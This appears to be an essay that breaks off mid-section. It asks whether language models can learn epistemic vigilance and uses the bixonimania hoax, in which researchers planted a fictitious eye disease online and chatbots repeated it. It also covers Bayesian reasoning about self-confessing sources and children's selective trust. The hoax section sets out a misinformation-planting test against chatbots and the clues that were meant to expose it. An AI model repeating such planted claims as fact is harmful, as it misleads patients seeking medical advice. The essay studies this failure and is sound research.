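# Can language models learn epistemic vigilance toward sources that undermine themselves?

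## What is a self-undermining source, and what is epistemic vigilance?

Bixonimania is a fictitious eye disease in which too much blue light supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented it with her team in 2024 to test whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would repeat medical misinformation from the web. The team wrote two blog posts and two scientific-looking papers about the disease. Chatbots told people about it even though the team had filled the papers with signs that none of it was real, including the words "this entire paper is made up" in one of them.

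A self-undermining source is a text that contains evidence against its own reliability, so a reader can find reasons to doubt it without consulting another source. That makes such texts a good test of what philosophers and psychologists call epistemic vigilance, the capacity to assess what others communicate and to believe it only as far as the source and the content deserve. Whether language models have this capacity, or could learn it, is two questions, because a model may read a text while answering, or its developers may have trained it on the text months earlier.

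### The planted clues

Osmanovic Thunström explained her reasoning in a May 2026 Scientific American podcast interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She had been teaching medical students how language models work, found that few people knew where the training data came from, and wanted an example that could be traced. She gave the disease a researcher and a university because she expected models to rank academic sources highly. She also put the disease's name in blogs, which web crawlers pick up. Then she planted clues that she thought human readers, at least, would notice.

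The first is the condition's name, which ends in "-mania", a psychiatric suffix that no doctor would give to a skin condition. Both papers list Lazljiv Izgubljenovic as lead author, a name that translates roughly as "the lying loser". They place him at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, but neither the university nor the city exists.

The team posted both papers as preprints, on a public server without peer review. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes a program that recognises the disease from photographs of eyelids. Its funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and the University of Fellowship of the Ring. The acknowledgements thank a colleague at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise. Six passages state that the patients, the disease, a reference or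 the whole paper is fictional. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a clinical trial of blue light with an "r-BS design" and calls its participants "made-up" in three places.

None of these nine admissions appears in either preprint's abstract, so someone who read only the abstracts would have just an odd name and some odd numbers as hints. The best-known admission, "this entire paper is made up", is in the Results section of the first preprint, just after the claim of 92% accuracy.

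### What the chatbots answered, and who cited the paper

The journal *Nature* reported the experiment on 7 April 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* relays the answers that *Nature* collected from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

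In her own tests, Osmanovic Thunström would start by mentioning pink eyelids, and the chatbot would suggest conjunctivitis, then allergies. The conversation reached bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and brought up long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses.

People took the disease seriously too. In November 2024 three dermatologists published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes, in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*. In their discussion they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked it to blue light, and added that research on the mechanism was under way. They cited the second preprint, and their reference list includes the "lying loser" author's name and the words "r-BS design". Smithsonian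 magazine infers that scientists who cited the preprints had not read them. That seems right, and the abstract alone would have supplied all three claims: it mentions a "recently identified" condition, a link to blue light, and a need for research on mechanisms.

The journal retracted the study on 30 March 2026. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Retraction* (2026), which carries their names although they disagree with it, cites three irrelevant references as the reason, "including one reference to a fictitious disease". For the sixteen months before that, the literature contained a sentence about bixonimania in which the name was the only remaining clue that the disease was fictitious. Retraction also does not reliably stop people from citing a paper. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made the models treat the disease as more credible, which is plausible, but nobody has tested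 it.

### How a language model takes in a text

To say what the chatbots did wrong, one has to know how the claim reached them.

Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a large part of everything people have published (*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, 2026). The model's weights, a huge set of numbers, turn any stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each next token, which is a word or a piece of one). The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. It does this by reducing −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. This loss is 4.6 when *p* = 0.01 and 0.7 when *p* = 0.5. The loss doesn't measure whether the text is true. A model learns to give Paris as the capital of France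 because that helps it predict text about France, and it can learn to give bixonimania as a rare disorder of the eyelids for the same reason. Each prediction also depends only on the words before it, so a confession three pages after an abstract doesn't affect the predictions for that abstract.

Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a set of texts or conversations chosen for a purpose. It changes the model's weights by the same mechanism as the original training, but uses far less text. Companies use finetuning to turn a predictor of web text into an assistant that answers questions. Researchers use it to teach a model a particular claim and then see how the model behaves. Finetuning is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, and it lets researchers control exactly which texts they add to the model's training.

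During in-context reading, the model has the text in view as it answers, because a user pasted it in or a search tool fetched it. The weights don't change, so the text has no influence after the conversation ends. A claim and the confession that undermines it can both be in view, so the model can compare them. In absorption, training stores a claim in the weights, and the model later answers as if the claim were true. The model can no longer consult the document, so it knows where the claim came from and whether the author disowned it only if training stored that information too.

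Most chatbots now combine live web retrieval with what the model learned in training, but they are inconsistent about when they search, as Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* explains. The same question can therefore draw on web pages one day and only on what the model learned in training the next.

### Which answers could have drawn on the clues?

The dates settle more of this than most retellings of the story suggest.

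| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-March 2024 | The first blog post about bixonimania appears on Medium |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot calls the disease intriguing and relatively rare |
| 15 April 2024 | The team submits the first preprint |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | *Cureus* publishes the study that cites the second preprint |
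| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that study |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

*AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (Kumar, 2026), an article by a physician, gives the day of Copilot's answer. It also dates the publication of "the paper" to 15 March 2024, which would have given Copilot a month to find it. But the preprint server's version record for Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024) shows that the server received the paper on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online on 26 April. This rules out the March date for the paper, though that date fits the first blog post.

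So Copilot produced its answer two days before the team had submitted any paper. The sentence "this entire paper is made up" was not yet online in either preprint, so Copilot cannot have overlooked it, and the admissions that Kumar, Smithsonian magazine and Osmanovic Thunström quote all come from the preprints. Copilot did have the name, and perhaps a blog post. Smithsonian magazine dates the Gemini and ChatGPT answers only to April 2024. The first preprint was online for the last five days of that month, and the second was not yet online, so the second paper's "fifty made-up individuals", which the press often quotes, cannot have been available for any of the April answers.

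The claim is much more likely to have reached the chatbots through live search than through training. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment with training in mind, and she describes Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation whose archive of web pages feeds most language models, as the place "where it starts". But training a large model takes weeks or months, and companies do it in batches, as the technology magazine Stuff explains. A blog post from mid-March would have had to pass through a crawl, a training run and a product release in about four weeks to reach Copilot's weights by 13 April, which is hardly credible. Search was already available to these chatbots. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Was ChatGPT Set Up to Fail?* (2023) lists both Bing, whose chatbot became Copilot, and Bard, which became Gemini, as connected to the internet by August 2023, and the Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism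 research at Oxford, describes Bard as able to retrieve web pages in real time. Osmanovic Thunström's remark that the models picked up her blogs "immediately" also suggests live search.

Copilot may instead have used no document at all. A question that names bixonimania implies that the disease exists, and a model that has never seen the word can still write a fluent sentence about it. "Relatively rare" is a safe description of any unfamiliar disease. Gemini's answer is stronger evidence that a model used a document. Nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests blue light, so unless the question supplied that detail, Gemini got it from a page. The symptom conversations are stronger evidence still, since no model would produce this particular word by chance. Some text about the disease must have reached the model, either through a search or through its weights. Which one depends on the date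 of the conversation and whether the chatbot searched. For a conversation in 2025, with newer models and the *Cureus* article in circulation, either is possible.

### What the demonstration leaves open

Osmanovic Thunström set out to show students that a made-up disease could spread from a blog to a chatbot, and she did. Her experiment was not designed to measure whether the clues made any difference, and it doesn't show whether they did. Measuring that would require a second set of papers, identical except that the confessions were removed, and a comparison of how often models endorsed each disease. A third set with a sensible name in place of "bixonimania" would also help. The experimenter would need to know which passages the search tool had given the model, and to ask each question many times, since the same chatbot gives different answers on different days.

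Without those comparisons, quite different explanations fit the same facts. The models may have read the confessions and given them no weight, or they may never have seen them because the search tool passed on only an abstract or a snippet. The clues may even have worked to some extent, and without them the chatbots would have endorsed the disease sooner and more firmly. In Osmanovic Thunström's conversations, bixonimania came up last, after the ordinary explanations. That could be a sign of doubt about the source, but it could equally be because rare diseases belong at the end of any sound diagnosis, and bixonimania affects one person in 90,000 according to the first preprint's abstract. The papers' clinical look may also have had an effect, separate from their content.

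The later answers are almost as hard to interpret. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that in March 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", and a few days later treated it as real. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. The skeptical answer came before *Nature* had exposed the hoax, so the model may have inferred from the name or the papers that something was wrong.

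By 20 April 2026, according to Kumar, many commercial models were answering that nobody can have bixonimania because the disease is fictional. Kumar credits the companies with updating their databases immediately. But thirteen days is a short time in which to retrain a model, and search is a simpler explanation, since anyone who looked up the word after 7 April found *Nature*'s report that it was a hoax. The preprint server's withdrawal notice for *Bixonimania*, which gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason, also helped. A chatbot that repeats *Nature*'s verdict is using a good source to judge a bad one, which is useful to patients but doesn't show that the chatbot could have recognised the bad source unaided.

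### Four kinds of cue

The preprints are more useful as examples than as an experiment. Their clues fall into four kinds, which require different things of a reader.

| Kind of cue | Examples from the two preprints | What a reader must bring |
|---|---|---|
| Confession | "This entire paper is made up"; a reference marked as fictional | An understanding of the sentence |
| Impossible affiliation | Asteria Horizon University; the Sideshow Bob Foundation; a lab on the USS Enterprise | Knowledge of which institutions exist |
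| Category error | "-mania" for a condition of the eyelids; "blue" light at 500–700 nanometres; Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z | Knowledge of what a term applies to |
| Internal impossibility | Fifty participants in all, but fifty in each group; random assignment of people already recruited for one group | A comparison of one passage with another |

Confessions are mostly the easy case for a reader who reaches them. But a reader can miss them, because they take up only a few words in a long text that otherwise reads like an ordinary research paper.

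Some impossible affiliations are easier to spot than others. Anyone who has watched *Star Trek* will recognize the Starfleet Academy as fictional. Asteria Horizon University is harder to reject because the reader has to know that it doesn't exist, and Osmanovic Thunström grants that a reader could miss it because there are so many universities. The first preprint does offer a clue, since it spells the name "Asteria" in the funding statement and "Austeria" in the description of the ethics approval.

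Recognizing the category errors takes a little specialist knowledge. Light between 500 and 700 nanometres runs from green to red, and blue light has shorter wavelengths. The Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin by how it responds to the sun, runs from type I to type VI and has no letters. Several of these errors, unlike the confessions, appear in the abstracts. A model that received only an abstract from its search tool would have had few other cues.

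Internal impossibilities need the least outside knowledge and the most work. Some are plain once one compares two passages, such as the fifty participants of the second preprint's abstract who become a hundred in its table. Others take arithmetic. The first preprint reports that its program finds 94% of the people who have the disease, clears 90% of those who do not, and is right 92% of the time overall. Overall accuracy is an average of the other two figures, weighted by the share *s* of images that show the disease:

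0.92 = 0.94*s* + 0.90(1 − *s*)

This gives *s* = 0.5, allowing for rounding, so about half the images show bixonimania. According to the abstract, the study used millions of images, and the disease affects one person in 90,000, or about 90,000 people worldwide. To collect one million pictures of them, the researchers would have had to photograph every patient about eleven times. This inconsistency may not be deliberate. Invented numbers tend not to fit together, so this kind of cue also appears in fabricated papers whose authors meant to deceive.

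### Epistemic vigilance

The term "epistemic vigilance" comes from Sperber and colleagues (2010), whose article *Epistemic Vigilance* draws on philosophy, linguistics and psychology. Humans rely on one another for most of what they know, which exposes them to accidental and deliberate misinformation. If that risk went unchecked, listening to others would stop being beneficial. Since it evidently is beneficial, Sperber and colleagues argue, humans must have several different cognitive mechanisms that keep the risk down.

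The abilities are of two kinds, source vigilance and content vigilance. Source vigilance is assessing the speaker, who may mislead by accident because she is incompetent, or on purpose because she doesn't have the hearer's interests at heart. Content vigilance is assessing whether what she communicates is coherent and whether it is plausible given what the hearer already believes. Either kind alone can give the hearer reason to doubt a claim. For example, a hearer may doubt a sensible-sounding claim because a known liar made it, or an absurd one even when it comes from an honest friend.

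Impossible affiliations are matter for source vigilance, category errors and internal impossibilities for content vigilance. A confession belongs to both. It is part of the content, but what it conveys is a fact about the source, and the reader has to carry it over to every other sentence in the text. (How much it should then count is less obvious than it looks, given that it comes from the very author it discredits.)

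Vigilance in this sense differs from suspicion. Hearers who trust nobody are safe from liars but also learn nothing, which defeats the purpose Sperber and colleagues give for vigilance. Hearers benefit from discernment, which means trusting good sources more than bad ones. Blanket doubt lowers trust in good and bad sources alike. The two are easy to confuse in a test that contains only bad sources, because a reader who rejects everything gets a perfect score.

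People do not always manage discernment either. In Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, the Cambridge social scientists Jonathan Goodman and Mariam Rashid describe a public event at which four speakers presented research and the audience voted on who was lying. One liar was an actor posing as a climate researcher, and the other was a real researcher who had falsified her results. The audience cast most of its votes against the two honest speakers. It found one woman's results, on lives saved through radio broadcasts, too good to be true. It doubted an astrophysicist partly because of the name of her field, galactic archaeology, which one voter thought "too cool a name to exist". Four speakers at a festival are too few to measure how well people detect lies. Still, this audience was vigilant enough but looked at the wrong things. An odd name is a good reason to doubt "bixonimania"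 but not "galactic archaeology", and telling the difference requires knowing what "-mania" means in medicine or what astronomers do with the chemistry of old stars.

For a language model, "belief" can mean just a tendency to answer as if a claim were true, which makes vigilance testable. Suppose a user gives the model the first preprint and asks what to do about pink eyelids. A vigilant model would point out that the authors disown their own paper, and it would not recommend blue-light glasses based on it. Vigilance in training would have to show up later, when the paper is no longer in the prompt. Suppose developers train a model on the bixonimania preprints and a sound paper on conjunctivitis. If someone describes sore, pink eyes months later, a vigilant model would draw on the conjunctivitis paper and not on the preprints.

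## How much should a text's own confession count against it?

When a reader finds "this entire paper is made up" in a paper about bixonimania, her belief in the disease should usually fall back to about where it was before she opened the paper, and no lower. The sentence seems to pose a puzzle. If the paper is unreliable, she has no reason to believe anything in it, including that sentence. But if she ignores the sentence, she loses her reason for thinking the paper unreliable. The puzzle can be solved, and with some rough numbers she can use the solution to estimate how far her belief should fall.

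### Why the confession is not a paradox

The puzzle resembles the liar paradox, whose simplest version is the sentence "This sentence is false." If that sentence is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true (*Liar Paradox*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011).

"This entire paper is made up" would normally mean that the authors invented their patients and results, which they can say truthfully and without paradox. If a pedantic reader takes it to mean that every sentence in the paper is false, including this one, then it is simply false as long as the paper contains at least one true sentence elsewhere, as nearly every paper does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* calls sentences of this type contingent liars. Its example is "It is raining, and this sentence is false", which is paradoxical if it is raining and false if it isn't.

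In the ancient version of the paradox, Epimenides, a Cretan, supposedly said that all Cretans are liars. Philosophy Now's *Epimenides and Truth* offers a simple solution, that Epimenides was lying and some other Cretan is honest. Talanker (2026), in *Liar Paradox and the Rhetoric of Group Self-Deprecation*, quotes Aristotle's remark that a man may be "absolutely a liar yet tell the truth in some respects".

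So the reader can believe the confession without contradicting herself, but an example from the philosopher John Pollock makes it look doubtful that she should. In *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994), a man called Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink. People generally tell the truth, so the listener has a reason to think that the elephant looks pink, and therefore that it is pink. But she also knows that Robert becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants. If she believes him, she has to conclude that he is unreliable and stop believing him.

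Pollock concludes that she should not accept Robert's report. His rules give a similar result for a circle of accusers. Jones calls Smith unreliable, Smith calls Robertson unreliable, and Robertson calls Jones unreliable. Smith also says that it is raining. The listener can't work out which accusations to accept, but they still remove her reason to believe Smith about the rain. A reader who applied this approach to the preprint would accept neither its confession nor its claims about the disease. That result is safe but seems too weak, because surely she has learned that the paper is a fake.

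A reader can treat a paper's confession that its study was made up as evidence without taking the author's word for it, by considering how often different kinds of author write such a thing. People who have run a real study almost never say they made it up. Most people who have invented a study don't say so either, since they want readers to believe them, but hoaxers and satirists sometimes do. The confession is therefore much more common in invented papers than in real ones, which makes it strong evidence of invention. Similarly, a doctor can take a patient's saying "I'm confused" as a sign of confusion without first establishing that the patient is a reliable witness.

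### Admissions against interest

American courts apply a related idea to hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert. They generally exclude hearsay, but one exception covers statements that damage the speaker. The reason, Justice O'Connor wrote in the Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994), is that reasonable people, even ones who are "not especially honest", tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying.

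The case also shows that such an admission adds little credibility to the statements around it. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's rental car. Harris confessed to transporting it and said it belonged to a man named Williamson. Admitting that he knew about the cocaine gave up his only possible defence, so that part was credible. Naming Williamson did him no harm and might have earned him a shorter sentence. The Court held that the incriminating parts of a confession do not make the other parts more believable, and noted that mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie. It sent the case back so that a lower court could examine Harris's statements one by one.

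The same goes for the preprint. Its authors' admission that they invented their patients doesn't support their claim of 92% accuracy, even if it makes them seem honest about the rest.

An admission can also harm the speaker less than it appears to. Talanker points out that an Athenian who called all Cretans liars would have sounded prejudiced, whereas a Cretan who says it seems to be harming himself. But he also argues that such a speaker may be trying to make lying look normal, which would be useful to a liar. Osmanovic Thunström's confession did her little harm, since she planted it for readers to find. The argument from self-interest therefore doesn't really fit her case, but the argument from frequencies still does, because researchers reporting real studies have no reason to plant such a sentence.

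### Inventing a study and inventing a disease

Something that looks red is usually red. If a viewer learns that a red lamp is shining on the object, she no longer has a reason to think it is red. She hasn't gained a reason to think it isn't, because red things also look red under red light. Pollock calls this kind of evidence an undercutting defeater. It removes the support that other evidence gave to a conclusion, whereas a rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as a catalogue that lists the object as white.

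The confession "We invented this study" undercuts the claim that the disease exists by removing the study as evidence for it. It doesn't show that the claim is false, because people can invent studies of real diseases, such as a fraudulent trial of eye drops for conjunctivitis. "We invented this disease" rebuts the claim, because it is evidence that the disease doesn't exist. The first bixonimania preprint contains both kinds of confession.

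An undercutting confession calls for discounting, which means giving the claim less weight, so that belief moves back toward where it was before. Inversion goes further and treats the claim as evidence of its opposite. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, give the example of a used-car dealer who says that one car is better than another, which a customer takes as a sign that it is worse. Inversion makes sense there if the dealer knows which car is better and wants to sell the worse one. But someone who makes up data usually hasn't investigated the question, and would have written the same paper whether or not the claim was true.

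Philosophers make the same distinction about a person's own faculties. Egan and Elga (2005) argue in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* that learning that a faculty doesn't track the truth well calls for a very different response from learning that it tends toward the wrong answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a paper claims that a new eye disease exists. Before reading it, the reader gives the claim a probability of 0.10. She thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the author tracks the truth. An author who tracks the truth would make the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false, while any other author would make it with probability 0.5 either way. The numbers are invented, but the structure is standard.

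The probability that the author makes the claim is then:

- if the disease exists: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86
- if it doesn't: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines these with the starting belief:

0.10 × 0.86 / (0.10 × 0.86 + 0.90 × 0.095) ≈ 0.50

So the paper raises her belief from 0.10 to about 0.50. It also lowers her trust in the author, from 0.90 to about 0.71, because a surprising claim is more likely to come from someone who isn't tracking the truth. Collins and colleagues found in experiments that people spontaneously trust a source less after it makes an unexpected claim.

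Now she reaches the confession, "we invented this study". Suppose that an author who tracks the truth writes such a sentence once in 10,000 papers, perhaps as a joke or because someone tampered with the file, and that an author who doesn't track it writes one once in 20. The probability of getting both the claim and the confession is:

- if the disease exists: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.002581
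- if it doesn't: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.002505

These are almost equal, so the paper now gives her almost no evidence about the disease. Bayes' rule moves her belief from 0.10 to 0.103. Her trust in the author falls to about 0.005.

Only the ratio between the two confession rates matters, which here is 500. Other ratios give other answers:

| How many times more common the statement is among authors who don't track the truth | Belief after reading the claim and the statement |
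|---|---|
| Half as common | 0.57 |
| Equally common | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.21 |
| 50 times | 0.13 |
| 500 times | 0.10 |

Confessions by fabricators can therefore be rare and still be strong evidence. If only one fabricator in 200 confessed, the ratio would be 50, and belief would still fall most of the way to zero. The rate of confessions in honest papers matters more. If vandals inserted fake confessions into one honest paper in 100, the ratio would drop to 5, and belief would fall only to about 0.29.

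Impressive detail doesn't make the paper much more believable either. Suppose it describes such a careful trial that a truth-tracking author would make a false claim only once in 1,000 cases. Without the confession, belief would rise to 0.65, but with it belief stays at 0.10. The calculation multiplies the strength of the content by the reliability of the source, so even excellent content adds almost nothing when the source is worthless. *Argument Content and Argument Source* reports two experiments in which people's judgments of arguments followed the same multiplicative pattern.

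### What the example assumes

The calculation's most basic independence assumption is that the truth of a claim has no influence on whether its author is reliable. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) defend this for ordinary claims in *Formal models of source reliability*. They argue that it would be absurd if vaccines' causing autism changed the character of the person who reports it. They allow exceptions, such as the claim that humans suffer from confirmation bias, which, if true, makes the humans who report it less reliable.

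The example also assumes that, for a given kind of author, the chance of a confession doesn't depend on whether the disease exists. That is reasonable for "we invented this study" but clearly wrong for "we invented this disease". If the paper also includes the second sentence, and authors are ten times as likely to write it when there is no such disease, belief in the disease falls again, from 0.10 to about 0.01. The second sentence is rebutting evidence, which can lower belief below its starting point without any inversion.

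Finally, an author who doesn't track the truth makes the claim half the time, as if tossing a coin. This assumption comes from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, whose *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* also applies such models to faulty measuring devices. In their basic model, a reliable source never makes a mistake and an unreliable one answers at random. Under that stricter model, with the starting numbers above, belief rises from 0.10 to 0.68 after the claim and falls back to 0.10 after the confession.

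Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, argues for treating unreliable sources as systematically biased rather than random. This suits fabricators, since someone who invents a paper about a new disease will nearly always write that the disease exists. But the change makes little difference here. If an unreliable author always makes the claim, whether or not it is true, belief rises to 0.41 instead of 0.50, and the confession still brings it back to 0.10.

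A reader should believe a claim less after reading it if its author prefers false claims. The philosopher Erik Olsson's model allows for such authors, with reliability ranging from perfect accuracy through randomness to consistent lying. If the reader were sure that the author makes the claim with probability 0.05 when it is true and 0.9 when it is false, her belief should drop from 0.10 to 0.006. A confession of invention alone doesn't justify such a drop, because it gives no sign that the author knew the truth and avoided it.

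Merdes and colleagues tested how well such models work when nobody tells the reader how reliable the source is. Their simulated agents received ten reports from one source and revised their belief and their trust after each. They were hardly more accurate than an agent that kept its trust fixed at 0.66. Agents that began with mild trust and no special knowledge of the topic also failed to recognise a consistent liar, even in Olsson's model, which can represent one. They were judging the source by how well its reports fitted beliefs that the source had helped to form.

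A text's confession is valuable because readers can recognize it without expertise in the subject. Someone who knows nothing about eye disease can't judge whether a paper on bixonimania is plausible, but she can know that researchers with real patients don't describe them as fictional.

### Hard cases

The calculation requires judging which claims a confession covers and how much more common the confession is among authors who made those claims up than among authors who didn't. No formula supplies these judgements, and either is easy to get wrong.

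The easiest mistake is to count a confession against a text that only quotes it. Smithsonian Magazine printed the words "This entire paper is made up" in a sound article about the bixonimania experiment. The words refer to the preprint, so they are no reason to doubt the magazine. If anything, quoting them counts slightly in a reporter's favour, since it suggests that somebody read past the abstract. A reader who rejected the article because of those words would lose one of the best available sources on the subject.

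A history of a hoax poses the same problem at greater length. It may spend pages on the disease's symptoms, the supposed discoverer and his university before explaining that none of them exists. Someone who reads only one of those pages will learn the hoax as fact, but a reader who finishes the book should believe in the disease less than she did at the start, because a good source has denied it. With the numbers above, and assuming that an author who doesn't make the claim denies it, a denial would lower her belief from 0.10 to about 0.02.

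Novels carry a confession on the copyright page that their characters and events are imaginary. This is no reason to doubt a novel that says the Seine runs through Paris. The notice covers the plot, and careful and careless novelists both print it, so it isn't evidence of how well the author researched the city. A novel is still a poor source on train times, because novelists are free to change them, but that would be true without the notice.

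Satire sometimes justifies a little inversion, which means treating a claim as evidence against itself. A satirist who writes that a minister has appointed his dog to the cabinet chose the story partly because it didn't happen. The headline is therefore more likely to appear if it is false, so readers should believe it slightly less than they did before, though it was already improbable. Background details such as the minister's name deserve ordinary trust, because the joke works only if the minister exists and readers recognise his habits.

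A frank limitations section often makes a study more credible, even though it looks like a confession. Suppose that careless authors, who produce the bad sources, admit their study's weaknesses half as often as careful ones do. Then an admission raises belief from 0.50 to 0.57 in the table above. But specific admissions can still undercut specific claims. If the authors write that nobody confirmed the diagnoses, every result that depends on the diagnoses is weaker, even if their honesty deserves credit.

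A general admission of fallibility barely weakens a text's individual claims. Pollock discusses the paradox of the preface, in which an author who is confident of each claim in his book admits that the book probably contains a mistake. If the author makes 300 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. He is right to expect an error somewhere, but readers are still justified in believing each claim. Pollock notes that if such an admission defeated every claim in a book, he would have no justification for believing that Alaska exists, since he had only read about it.

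An odd name is weak evidence of fabrication, because plenty of real institutions have one, such as Slippery Rock University in Pennsylvania. Fabricators who want to deceive tend to choose respectable names, so odd names might be at most twice as common among fakes, which would lower belief from 0.50 to 0.41. Whether the institution exists matters far more, and a reader can look that up.

Oddness can even make a claim more credible. Bovens and Hartmann's *Testimony* (2003) discusses reports that are "too odd not to be true". When several independent witnesses tell the same unlikely story, it may deserve more confidence than a likelier one, because they are unlikely to have each come up with it by chance. This works only if the witnesses are independent, and in all the texts that mentioned bixonimania before the exposure, the word came from one research team.

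## How do children detect unreliable informants?

In experiments spanning more than twenty years, four-year-olds have generally preferred to learn new words from someone who has named things correctly before, and three-year-olds have done so when the task was easy enough. The results show that epistemic vigilance requires more than one ability, since a child can notice that a speaker has said something wrong and still believe the speaker's next claim.

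### The selective-trust experiment

The basic method comes from Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, used a version that goes like this:

1. The child watches a film of two women at a table, one in a pink shirt and one in a yellow shirt. A man puts down a spoon and asks each woman to name it. One says "That's a spoon" and the other says "That's a duck."
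2. They do the same with three more objects that the child knows.
3. The experimenter asks the child which woman was not very good at answering.
4. The child sees something she can't name, such as a plastic part from a toilet, and the experimenter asks which woman she would like to ask about it.
5. One woman calls it a "fep" and the other a "riff". The experimenter asks the child which name she thinks is right.

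Both words are invented, so the child can judge them only by each woman's past accuracy. If the child ignored that, she would side with the accurate woman about half the time.

Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) tested three- and four-year-olds with one speaker who was always right and one who was always wrong. Children who could say which speaker was which then accepted new names from the accurate one, while the other children were less selective. *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) found this preference in four-year-olds but not in three-year-olds. Both age groups preferred a speaker who knew the names of things to one who said she didn't.

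Few people outside the laboratory are always right or always wrong, so Pasquini and colleagues varied the speakers' accuracy. They also made the speakers easier to tell apart by keeping them in the same seats and referring to them by shirt colour. The table shows the share of new names that children accepted from the more accurate speaker.

| Accuracy of the two speakers | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
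|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (second experiment) | 55% | 69% |
| 75% and 25% (second experiment) | 51% | 62% |

The four-year-olds beat chance in every row, but the three-year-olds did so only in the first two. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds stop trusting anyone who makes a single error. A child who does this has no basis for choosing when both speakers have erred, and some children objected that both women were "not very good".

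Four-year-olds seem to keep some kind of tally, but the experiments don't show whether they count errors or work out a proportion. A child who only counts errors would distrust someone with four mistakes in a hundred statements as much as someone with four in four. Pasquini and colleagues propose a test with one speaker who is wrong four times out of eight and another who is wrong four times out of four. Only a child who tracks proportions, or who counts correct answers, should prefer the first.

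### How solid is the effect?

*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined 88 experiments on three- to six-year-olds and found a medium-to-large preference for knowledgeable informants. Older children still favoured the more knowledgeable informant when she also had unappealing social traits, but three-year-olds did not.

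*How Children Learn From Others* (Sobel and Finiasz, 2020) reviewed 63 papers with 6,525 children. When the speakers differed only in accuracy or expertise, children accepted the better speaker's word 67% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A child who followed the speakers' records on a third of the questions and guessed on the rest would score about the same.

The two reviews disagree about the effect of age. Tong and colleagues found that four-year-olds were more likely than three-year-olds to accept a knowledgeable informant's claims. Sobel and Finiasz found no relation between age and whether children accepted claims, though older children were better at saying who was reliable and at choosing whom to ask. Their review included children under three and treated age as a continuous scale, which may explain the difference.

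Publication bias is a worry with small studies of children. If researchers had published small studies only when they found an effect, smaller samples should show larger effects, but Sobel and Finiasz found no such pattern. Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024), in *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, call the effect in preschoolers well established. Corriveau, Meints and Harris (2009) report that three- and four-year-olds still favour the more accurate informant a week later.

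*Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger*, a field experiment with 240 children, tested whether a stranger's accuracy affects children's trust when trusting could be dangerous. An unfamiliar adult told a child something that the child knew to be true or false, then tried to lead the child to another part of the school grounds. When the stranger was a woman, children were less willing to go with her if she had been wrong, and the difference grew with age. When the stranger was a man, children were reluctant whether he had been right or wrong.

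### Contradictions and circular explanations

A child has to know what a spoon is to notice that someone is wrong to call it a duck. Two sets of experiments test something closer to a self-undermining source.

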